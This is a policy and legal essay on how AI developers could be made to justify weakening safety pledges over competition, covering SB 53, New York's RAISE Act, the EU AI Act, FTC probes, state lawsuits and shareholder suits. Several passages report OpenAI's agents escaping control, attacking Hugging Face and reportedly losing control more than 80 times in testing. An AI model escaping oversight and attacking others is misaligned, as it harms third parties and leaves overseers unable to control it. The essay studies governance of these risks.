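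Suppose a developer's framework promises three outside safety tests before each release. A rival is about to launch a similar model, so the developer skips two of the tests and releases its own model on 1 March. The developer has broken SB 53, regardless of what the rival did. If it had amended the framework on 28 February to require only one test, the release would have complied. The developer would then have had until 30 March to publish the change and a justification, which could have been a single sentence about the rival.

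The attorney general could still challenge a dishonest justification. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about a developer's catastrophic risks or how it manages them, unless the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This exception resembles the rule in *Staley*, where a manufacturer lost because it had not checked reports of its rivals' prices. A developer that blamed a competitor's weak safeguards without investigating them might lose for the same reason, if a court treated the claim as a statement about how the developer manages risk.

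Two other provisions could help show a company's real reason for changing its framework. A developer may redact trade secrets from the documents it publishes under the law, but it must keep the unredacted versions for five years. It also must not retaliate against employees responsible for handling safety incidents if they report a suspected violation to the attorney general.

SB 53 has proved narrower than some of its supporters wanted. It requires developers to report a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured, or if the incident meets another part of a strict definition. Pho reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) that the law did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen the law after the attack, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California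 to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of possibly violating SB 53, California's AI safety law. The group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If that commitment was part of the framework SB 53 requires, competition would not excuse the omission. But the Midas Project could not sue OpenAI over it, because only the attorney general can seek penalties under the law.

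### Comparisons with other developers' models

SB 53 does not count the risk from information that people can already get in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". Foundation models are general-purpose AI models, such as those that power chatbots. A developer can therefore make the marginal risk argument that a dangerous recipe is already in a library book, but not that a rival's chatbot will also supply it.

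The law covers only models that would "materially contribute" to a catastrophe, so a developer might also argue that its model adds nothing if the attacker could have used a rival's. A court would probably reject this argument when the danger comes from information, because accepting it would make the words "other than a foundation model" almost pointless.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same exclusion. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act copies California's duties to publish a framework, follow it and justify changes. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that these limits were originally $10 million and $30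 million.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a catastrophe. A developer could use this clause to blame a rival whose model did the damage. The clause would not excuse a developer for breaking its own framework, because it concerns who caused the harm.

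New York could eventually demand more evidence than California does. A new office in its Department of Financial Services can write rules and may consider extra reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The office could perhaps require a developer that cites competition to name the rival and explain what it knows about that rival's safeguards. Illinois has also passed a law on the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

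Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026 by demanding documents and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The safety and security chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Under the Code, a developer can do less testing if its model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment, so a comparison with a rival's unsafe model would not qualify.

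### Legal frameworks and voluntary policies

OpenAI and Anthropic each satisfy these laws with a document separate from their better-known safety policies. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as both its framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU Code. The company kept its Preparedness Framework for its broader approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026).

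Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". Its framework for SB 53 is the Frontier Compliance Framework.

There are good reasons to keep the documents separate. Anthropic's voluntary policy is mainly about disasters far worse than the minimum SB 53 covers, such as threats to humanity's existence. A company might also promise less if every sentence of a voluntary policy could lead to a penalty. But keeping them separate lets a company put its most demanding promises in the document that is harder to enforce.

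OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets conditions for weakening safeguards because of a rival. If OpenAI ignored those conditions, it would break its duty to follow its SB 53 framework, the Governance Framework, only if that document contained the same promise. The Governance Framework promises that OpenAI will not release a model whose remaining risks exceed "acceptable" levels, but OpenAI has considerable freedom to decide what is acceptable.

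SB 53 gives more protection against false statements, because its ban covers what a developer says about catastrophic risk anywhere, including in a voluntary policy. OpenAI could not falsely claim to be following its Preparedness Framework, though it could probably stop following the framework and say so.

OpenAI and Anthropic both measure some of their danger thresholds against a baseline from a past year, so a rival's powerful new model cannot make theirs seem less dangerous by comparison on those thresholds. One of OpenAI's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. One of Anthropic's weapons thresholds uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. These baselines help determine how dangerous a model is, but not which safeguards are good enough.

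### States that have sued OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on OpenAI's own information about its restructuring. A year later, at the end of September 2026, the state subpoenaed documents from the company, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state sued OpenAI on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It claims that OpenAI actually broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before they attacked Hugging Face. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state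 still has to prove these claims.

The title page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state is seeking a court order as well as penalties, and the order could require OpenAI to change how it tests its models. A company can treat a $1 million fine as a cost of keeping up with its rivals, but paying money would not release it from a court order.

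In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, competition is part of the accusation. Attorney General Bonta wrote that the company "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Florida's earlier suit, over harm to ChatGPT's users, similarly alleges that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, put speed to market before safety while falsely assuring users that the product was safe, according to KAFE's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida sued on 1 June, partly under its deceptive practices law, and wants up to $10,000 per violation. If OpenAI answered either suit by describing how fast its rivals were moving, it would supply evidence of a motive for putting speed before safety.

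California's experience also suggests that a state with the power to demand documents may not get useful ones quickly. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI may dispute that account, and a judge can order the company to hand over more. Until then, the state knows much less than OpenAI about why the company made its decisions.

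### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. Its best-known case on changing a promise involved Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. Gateway had promised not to rent out customers' personal information without their consent. It then rented the information to marketers, and later rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. The FTC alleged that it was unfair to apply the new policy to information customers had provided under the old one. Gateway settled in 2004 and agreed not to share the older information without customers' express consent.

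In return for its promise, Gateway's customers had given the company something they could not take back. A pause commitment, by contrast, mostly protects people who are not customers. The closest equivalent might be a customer who bought a year's subscription because of the commitment, which the company then dropped a month later. Even then, the FTC would have to show that safety promises influenced customers' choices, and a refund might be enough to compensate them.

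Competitive pressure is no defence for deceiving customers. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, so the company's reasons hardly matter. In an unfairness case, the agency must also show that the harm to consumers outweighs any benefits to consumers or competition. A developer could argue that weakening a safeguard helped it offer a better or cheaper product, but it would need evidence that the public benefited, because its own market share would not count.

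The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. In October it sent both companies demands for documents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

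The investigation is about possible harm to consumers, and the reports do not mention the dropped pause commitment. But the marketing materials could show whether either company used its safety promises to win customers. The FTC could then compare those promises with the company's internal records, which outsiders have not been able to do.

### What shareholders can challenge

Anthropic's shareholders gained new rights when its shares began trading in November. Investors can sue a listed company that misled them about something important to its value. If the false statement was in the share offering documents, they don't have to prove the company knew it was false. For most other statements, they must show the company lied or was reckless.

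If a company tells investors that rivals forced it to weaken a pledge, that explanation must be honest, because competition does not excuse a false statement to investors. But investors would struggle to sue Anthropic for dropping its pause commitment, because it announced the change eight months before it published its prospectus. Anthropic also warned them about the dangers of AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300.

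A company can also argue that a statement was only an aspiration. After Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned over violations of company standards, shareholders sued, claiming that the company's ethics code had misled them. The Ninth Circuit rejected the suit in 2017 because it thought the code described how people at the company should behave and did not guarantee that they would.

Parts of Anthropic's policy would fit this defence. Anthropic describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a plan for improving its safeguards, as "not hard commitments". But it also writes that it "will maintain or improve" its existing protections against the misuse of its models for biological and chemical weapons. If Anthropic secretly weakened those protections while repeating that statement, investors would have a stronger case. They would still have to show that they lost money because of the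 deception, which would be difficult if the weaker protections had helped the company grow.

Anthropic, like OpenAI's business, is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Only shareholders can sue its directors for failing to balance profit against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. In a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price on 30 November, the threshold was about 18,800 shares. Members of the public cannot sue under this rule, even if a weaker safety policy endangers them.

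Shareholders who do sue will find it hard to win. Delaware law protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no personal conflict of interest, and chose something a sensible person could approve. So directors can probably defend the decision by citing fear of falling behind. They would need to show that they had considered the competition carefully, but not that a rival had left them no choice.

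## What an AI developer should have to prove

Directors who weaken a safety policy can probably defend themselves in Delaware by showing that they considered the competition carefully. In most other fields of law, a company has to prove more.

| Test | Harm required | Proof of cause | Alternatives | Self-created hardship | Burden of proof | Relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract law | An event makes the promise impracticable; higher costs or a market shift are not enough | The event must be the reason | Seller must still deliver what it can | Defeats the excuse | Company | Release from all or part of the promise |
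| Failing-firm defence | Grave probability of failure | Company would close without the merger | Must rule out reorganisation and look for a less harmful buyer | No firm rule | Company | The merger goes ahead |
| Meeting-competition defence | A rival's lower offer | Price must respond to that offer | No duty to look for any | No bar | Company | May match the rival's price, but not knowingly beat it |
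| Consent decree | Compliance becomes much more onerous, unworkable or harmful to the public | A significant change in facts or law | Change must fit the new facts | Company ordinarily cannot rely on a change it anticipated | Company | New terms, or an end to the decree |
| 1975 emission limits | Effective technology not available in time | No separate requirement | All good-faith efforts to comply | Bad faith bars relief | Companies first, then the EPA for its forecast | One extra year, with interim limits |
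| Small refineries | Disproportionate economic hardship | Hardship would not exist without the fuel standard | No duty to look for any | Little weight | Refinery, though the EPA must justify a refusal | Half or full exemption for a year |
| Union contract in bankruptcy | Company needs the changes to reorganise | Contract must stand in the way | Must negotiate first | Only as part of overall fairness | Company | Cancellation of the contract |
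| Charitable purpose | Unexpected circumstances, or a purpose that has become impossible, impracticable or wasteful | Circumstances must be the reason for the change | Must stay close to the founder's wishes | Little weight | Trustees | New means, or a similar purpose |

Companies that prove more harm mostly get more relief. A seller that uses the meeting-competition defence needs just a good reason to believe a rival has made a lower offer, but it can only match that offer. A failing firm must show it is close to collapse, and can then complete a merger that is usually permanent. Small refineries are an exception, since they can escape half their duty without showing their survival is at risk. The tests also differ on fault. A company that caused its own difficulty loses the contract defence, but the judge in the Barnes case let the gallery move even though the gallery's own lawsuit had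 helped deplete its funds. In almost every field the company has to prove its case, since it wants the exception and holds most of the evidence.

Permanently dropping a pause commitment gives an AI developer a great deal of relief, so the developer would need strong evidence if it had to meet a standard like the ones in the table.

### What a developer could file

The closest existing model is the application that a small carmaker submits for a hardship exemption. An AI developer that wanted to weaken a safety pledge because of its rivals could file similar evidence before the change took effect:

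- the rival's model, what it can do, what the developer knows about its safeguards, and how the developer found out
- two forecasts of the developer's revenue, cash and position against its rivals, one with the pledge and one without, both dated before the decision
- the alternatives it tried or rejected, such as a shorter delay, a release to a few trusted customers, a joint pause or a request for regulation
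- what it expected its rivals to do when it made the pledge
- the change it wants, why a smaller one would not be enough, when it will end, and who outside the company will review it

No law requires a developer to file all this. The list is an inference from the legal tests, not a published proposal, though some companies' policies cover parts of it. OpenAI has promised to confirm what a rival has done before weakening its own safeguards in response. Anthropic has promised to compare itself with competitors when it relies on marginal risk, and to describe what it did to encourage regulation. Neither has promised to show that it tried a shorter delay first.

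### Naming the rival

A developer should have to name the rival it is worried about, because nobody can check a general complaint about competition. Otherwise two developers could each point to the other's weak safeguards and relax their own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warned that standards could weaken together because several developers measure risk relative to competitors. If both developers had to name their rivals, a reviewer would notice that the second was relying on a change the first had just made.

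The developer could support its claim by testing the rival's public model. Suppose it sends both models 500 requests for help with a biological weapon, and experts judge that the rival's model gave dangerous help 200 times and the developer's model five times. That is good evidence that the rival's safeguards are weaker, at least against people who simply ask.

A developer's tests may show that a rival's system has a dangerous weakness, but they don't show that the danger will last. Anthropic defines marginal risk by comparison with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", and some risks from other systems are avoidable. If the developer sent its results to the rival, the rival might fix the problem within a week. The developer should therefore document whether it reported the weakness to the rival or to a government, and what happened next.

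### Forecasts made before the decision

The two forecasts are meant to show how much difference the pledge makes. For example, a developer might plan to release a model in March, two months before its closest rival. Keeping its pledge would delay the release by three months, to June, which would put the developer one month behind the rival instead of two months ahead. If the rival also delayed its model by two months, the developer would still be a month ahead.

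Rivals sometimes slow down too. Fortune (2026) reported in September that both Anthropic and OpenAI had recently paused training. A developer that assumes every competitor will continue at full speed exaggerates how far it would fall behind by keeping a pledge.

The date of a forecast matters because a company that has already decided to break its promise has a reason to forecast a bleak future. Even an honest company can misjudge what it will be willing to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read Anthropic's October prospectus to mean that the company would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. A month later, Anthropic announced that it had unilaterally delayed training its next model.

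The developer should also file its training schedule from before the decision. When Anthropic announced that delay, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether it was a real pause, since the company might have just finished the first stage of training for some new models and planned to spend those weeks on later stages anyway. The schedule would help show whether a developer that claims to have tried a delay actually gave anything up.

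A reviewer could keep the forecasts confidential and compare them with events a year later. Carmakers tended to overestimate the cost of new emission standards, and AI developers may do the same. If a developer exaggerated the harm in its last three forecasts, the reviewer would have good reason to discount the next one.

### Alternatives and requests for help

A developer that blames a collective action problem should be able to show that it tried to act collectively. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quoted an Anthropic essay in which the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so "in a verifiable manner". In September, International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) described private talks between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic about a shared body that could set safety standards. Records of such talks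 would be useful evidence. The developer would have a much better case if two rivals had agreed to pause and one had refused than if it had never asked them.

A developer could also show what it asked governments to do. GovAI thought that Anthropic's efforts in February to get stronger regulation fell short of what the company's own argument implied, although it acknowledged that the politics were difficult. Anthropic could file better evidence now, because in November Amodei outlined a law with five main elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside each company, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace of development overall.

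A developer that has asked for a law would still have to show that it needed to break its promise before the law existed. It would have to explain in the file why it couldn't delay for a month, keep its model for internal use, or sell it only to vetted customers. Anthropic has done some of these things, so it would have to explain why they would not work again.

### What the developer expected

A company that makes a safety pledge usually knows it has competitors. The rule for consent decrees counts an anticipated change against the company, so applying it to safety pledges would reward developers for not looking ahead, when people want them to anticipate danger.

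It would be better to ask what has changed since the pledge. If a developer had expected two careful rivals a year behind it but found five a month behind, one with no safeguards, its original forecast would support its case. If it had expected close and careless rivals from the beginning, it would have to explain why it made the pledge.

What the developer told other people also matters. Anthropic put its earlier exception, which applied if rivals were careless, in a footnote, and according to GovAI it did not correct people who thought the pause commitment was binding. A company should not be able to rely on an exception that it played down while it was gaining recruits and goodwill from the pledge.

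### A limited change

The developer should have to ask for the smallest change that would solve its problem. If a rival is about to overtake the developer, it might need to resume training a model but not release the model. If it is losing customers in one line of business, it might need to relax a safeguard only for them. GovAI's analysis suggested that Anthropic could have paired its new policy with more promises that did not depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or board approval before it released especially capable models.

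An end date would limit the damage if the reviewer made a mistake or circumstances changed. If an exception expired after 90 days unless renewed, the developer would have to check whether the rival is still careless. Anthropic's February change has no end date. Its current policy requires the company to delay a highly capable model only if the company is clearly in the lead or has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk.

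A developer could adapt Anthropic's rules for outside review. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, reviewers of its Risk Reports may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve each reviewer. Reviewers see almost everything that Anthropic removes from the public version and judge whether the redactions were justified. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

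But Anthropic must arrange such a review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for one. The reviewers comment on the risk but cannot stop the company from going ahead. If the same reviewers examined a proposal to weaken a pledge, they would also need to see the forecasts and the evidence about rivals.

### What a six-week delay would cost

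Anthropic's financial disclosures can be used to test a claim that it faced financial ruin. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17 billion for the three months ending in September. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Its original filing, which did not include that quarter, showed about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz.

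At $17 billion a quarter, Anthropic takes in about $7.8 billion in six weeks. If a six-week delay cost it a fifth of that revenue, it would lose about $1.6 billion, which is 1.1% of the $146.6 billion, or 1.2% of the earlier figure. If its costs stayed the same, its operating loss for the quarter would rise from $567 million to about $2.1 billion.

A fifth is probably too high for a delay in training. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, pointed out that the real delay did not affect the models Anthropic already sells. The company would lose revenue later, if a competitor released a better model before Anthropic released its next one.

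Longer delays would cost more, but even a year-long loss of half its revenue would use up less than a quarter of the money:

| Length of the loss | Share of revenue lost | Cost at the third-quarter rate | Share of $146.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 20% | $1.6 billion | 1.1% |
| Six months | 20% | $6.8 billion | 4.6% |
| One year | 20% | $13.6 billion | 9.3% |
| One year | 50% | $34 billion | 23% |

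Anthropic could not show that a six-week delay would ruin it. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) found that only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash reserves at the end of June. Even with no revenue, Anthropic could have paid its operating expenses at the third-quarter rate for about two years. It has since gone public, and ABC News reported that the share sale raised $81 billion.

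The table leaves out Anthropic's spending commitments, which total $895.4 billion, mostly for computing, with $70 billion due within 12 months (ABC News, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026). Williams calculated that the company needs hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to recoup that spending. A company with obligations this large might survive a short loss of revenue but not a permanent one.

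If Anthropic's revenue would otherwise have grown to $200 billion a year, just enough to cover its costs, and a long pause permanently reduced it by a fifth, the company would lose $40 billion a year and use up $146.6 billion in less than four years. To prove such losses, Anthropic would need to show that customers who left would not come back when it released its next model, and that it could not postpone the computing contracts or resell the capacity. Part of the hardship would be self-created, because Anthropic chose to sign those contracts.

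### The claim about influence

Anthropic's main argument is that if it fell behind, it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence other developers. Showing that Anthropic is wealthy would not refute this, because a company could have $100 billion and no influence over its competitors.

To support the claim, Anthropic would have to show that its influence depends on being ahead. The evidence so far is mixed. Amodei thinks being ahead helps, but concedes in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent without a lead.

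Anthropic, for example, seems to have had a great deal of influence through its original safety policy without being ahead. When it published the policy in September 2023, many people considered OpenAI's GPT-4 the strongest model available. GovAI counted 11 other companies that later adopted similar frameworks, and noted that these frameworks helped to shape laws in California, New York and the EU.

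One example cannot settle the matter. Governments also pressed developers to publish safety frameworks, including at a 2024 summit in Seoul, so Anthropic does not deserve all the credit. A framework also costs little to copy, whereas rivals might adopt an expensive security measure only if the market leader had it and customers began to demand it.

Anthropic could test the claim by listing, from its own records, its safety practices, when it adopted each one, when each rival adopted it, and which company had the best model at the time. Amodei says other companies become much more interested in a practice after a few job candidates cite it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. The company could count those candidates and check what the rivals did next. Amodei also says Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its lead many times to follow its mission. If its influence depends on its lead,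 rivals should have copied it less after those decisions.

For example, the records might show that rivals copied four of Anthropic's practices a year when it was ahead and three a year when it was second. If a delay put it in second place for six months, rivals would then copy about half a practice fewer. Anthropic would have to compare that loss with what it could achieve during the delay, such as better protection against theft. If the records instead showed that rivals copied none when it was second, the argument against a pause would be much stronger.

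The comparison would also have to include the harm Anthropic's lead causes by making other developers hurry. Counting only the benefits of its influence would be like counting what a refinery spends on credits but not the higher price it gets for its fuel.

### Secret safeguards

The most practical objection to this kind of test is that developers keep their safeguards secret, so a careful company might be unable to prove that a rival is careless. It would then have to keep its pledge while the rival went ahead.

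Under existing law, a seller does not have to prove what its rival charged, only that it investigated and had good reason for its belief about the price. The dairy company Borden kept its defence even though its customer refused to give details of a competing offer. Similarly, a developer that had tested a rival's public model, asked about its other safeguards and received no answer could rely on the evidence it had. The public would bear the risk of an honest mistake, so any resulting exception to the developer's commitment should be short.

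Independent evaluators could provide better evidence. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that each leading developer give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, so the team can check whether the developer is keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic has begun to do this voluntarily. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.

A single organisation with evaluators inside several companies could tell a regulator whether a rival's safeguards were weaker than the developer's without revealing the details to either company. This is plausible, since Anthropic and OpenAI both asked METR to review incidents involving their AI agents, Fortune reported. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can send them away, and developers in other countries may never let them in. For those developers, a reviewer would have to rely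 on public tests and whatever governments know.

### Antitrust risk

A developer would be unwise to phone a rival and ask about its plans, for much the same reason that the gypsum makers were unwise to ask about prices. A conversation about a rival's safeguards could easily turn into one about when it will release its next model.

Agreeing with competitors to pause is even riskier. Felstead explained that a court might treat the agreement as a limit on output, which antitrust law usually condemns without considering the reasons for it. Even if the court did consider the reasons, it might not accept safety as a justification. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because Congress had already decided that competition was beneficial.

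Felstead thought a company that pauses on its own faces little antitrust risk. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a plan in which a developer would pause work on a model that fails a safety test, and other developers would pause work on similar models. The plan would be easier to defend if each developer signed a separate contract with a shared auditor, but a court might still see it as an agreement between competitors.

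This is a serious obstacle to a joint pause, but not to a requirement that each company file evidence. A developer can test a public model and send its forecasts to a reviewer without agreeing to anything with its rivals. The reviewer would have to keep each company's plans secret from the others.

Antitrust law could also be a good explanation of why joint action failed. A developer that gives this reason should show that it tried to find a legal way to cooperate, for instance by asking the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a specific plan. The department and the FTC have been considering new guidance on cooperation between competitors. Felstead thought the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop at certain thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

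### Slow reviews

AI developers work much faster than courts and agencies. The FTC is supposed to rule on a request to change an order within 120 days, which is longer than the lead one US developer usually has over another. By the time a reviewer had decided that a rival's model was dangerous, the rival might have replaced it. Even the 30 days Anthropic gives its outside reviewers would use up a third of a three-month lead.

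A developer can shorten the wait by filing a forecast before it faces a decision. It often has time to do this because large models take months to plan and train. Anthropic wrote that a race against careless rivals "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it". It could have filed its evidence in February and asked for permission to use an exception if such a race began.

The reviewer could also treat reversible and irreversible changes differently. If a developer loosens a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses, it can restore the filter the same day, although it cannot take back answers the model has already given. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies people have made. A small reversible change might take effect after a week unless the reviewer objects, while an irreversible one would need approval first.

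Deciding quickly also carries risks. The UK authority that accepted Deliveroo's prediction of failure in April 2020 had abandoned that finding by June. A quick decision on an AI developer's claim could be wrong too, so the reviewer should re-examine the evidence before renewing an exception.

### Fewer and weaker pledges

A developer that would have to justify any retreat might promise less in the first place, which is probably the best argument against a strict test. It could easily write that it will "consider" pausing, or leave the pledge out.

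Many pledges are already vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the median developer a score of 18%. A developer that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Developers wrote these policies when they could mostly change them without proving anything, so a lenient test does not guarantee strong pledges, though a strict one might make them worse.

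Nobody has good evidence on the size of this effect, just as nobody knew whether donors would give less if the courts rewrote Beryl Buck's will. One way to reduce it is to let developers state their exceptions in advance. A developer could promise to pause for up to six months, or until a named kind of rival model appears. It would then have to prove only that the exception applied, and people who relied on the pledge would know its limits from the start.

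This would not remove the temptation to stretch an exception. GovAI warned that if Anthropic had kept both its pause commitment and its exception for careless rivals, the company would have had an incentive to argue that its model added little risk even if it added a lot. Outside reviewers could catch some of these arguments. But a strict test that applied only to companies that had chosen to make a pledge would still put them at a disadvantage against companies that had promised nothing.

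A law could reduce that disadvantage by setting minimum safeguards for every developer and applying the test to any company that wanted an exception. California and New York have made a start by requiring all the largest developers to publish frameworks, though the companies still decide how much to commit to in them.

### Harm to the public

Most of the legal tests are about harm to the company, but Anthropic argues that pausing would harm the public. One could object that a test of ruin or lost sales would overlook that harm, because a developer might be able to afford a pause that made a catastrophe more likely.

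Kodak had to prove both that it faced competition and that ending its decrees would benefit consumers. An AI developer could similarly be required to prove that weakening its pledge would make the public safer than keeping it. Showing that its products are useful or that its staff are more careful than a competitor's would not be enough, because both could be true whether or not it paused.

The argument would also have to be specific. Beryl Buck's trustees could not spend her money outside Marin County just because it would do more good elsewhere. Similarly, a developer should not be able to replace a promise to pause with a general aim of making AI go well, because almost any decision could be consistent with that aim.

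Anthropic profits if people accept its argument, and most of those who would suffer from a mistake have no say. In the Barnes case, the attorney general sided with the trustees, and the judge had to raise the difficult questions alone. Someone should therefore argue for the pledge. The reviewer could give that role to an independent expert with access to the confidential file, and invite public comment on the rest.

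### How strict the test should be

In the car emissions case, the court considered which mistake would do more harm. For a safety pledge, the two possible mistakes are excusing a developer that could safely have kept its promise and holding a developer to a promise when keeping it would make the world more dangerous.

Wrongly excusing a developer may have permanent consequences, since the developer cannot reverse a catastrophe or recover a model that thieves have copied. The excuse can also spread to other companies. GovAI worried that they would cite Anthropic's decision to justify weakening their own commitments without publishing more information in return.

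A mistaken refusal would delay the developer and any benefits its models bring the public. As in the emissions case, the company that had tried hardest to be careful might suffer most. If Anthropic is right about the effects of a lone pause, a refusal could also increase the risk of catastrophe by leaving less careful developers ahead. The comparison therefore does not automatically favour a strict test.

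The harm from wrongly refusing to excuse a developer depends on how long the pause lasts. Suppose that wrongly excusing the developer would add 0.5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and wrongly holding it to a six-week pause would add 0.1. A reviewer who wanted to minimise that chance should excuse the developer only if it is at least 83% likely to be right about the pause. If the pause would last a year, and wrongly holding the developer to it would also add 0.5 points, the threshold would fall to 50%.

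Nobody knows the real figures, but the example suggests a rule. A developer that wants to avoid a short pause should have to provide clear and convincing evidence for its claim. If the pause has lasted for months and the developer is falling well behind, it should only have to show that its claim is more likely than not to be true. The lower standard could also apply to a small, reversible change with an end date, because wrongly accepting the claim would do less harm.

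A developer should have to provide the strongest evidence to remove a pause commitment permanently, since the change also covers future models whose dangers nobody can yet assess. Anthropic did not provide that evidence in February, when it could not yet name a rival that had forced it to make the change. A temporary exception would have kept the commitment in force until Anthropic could name one.
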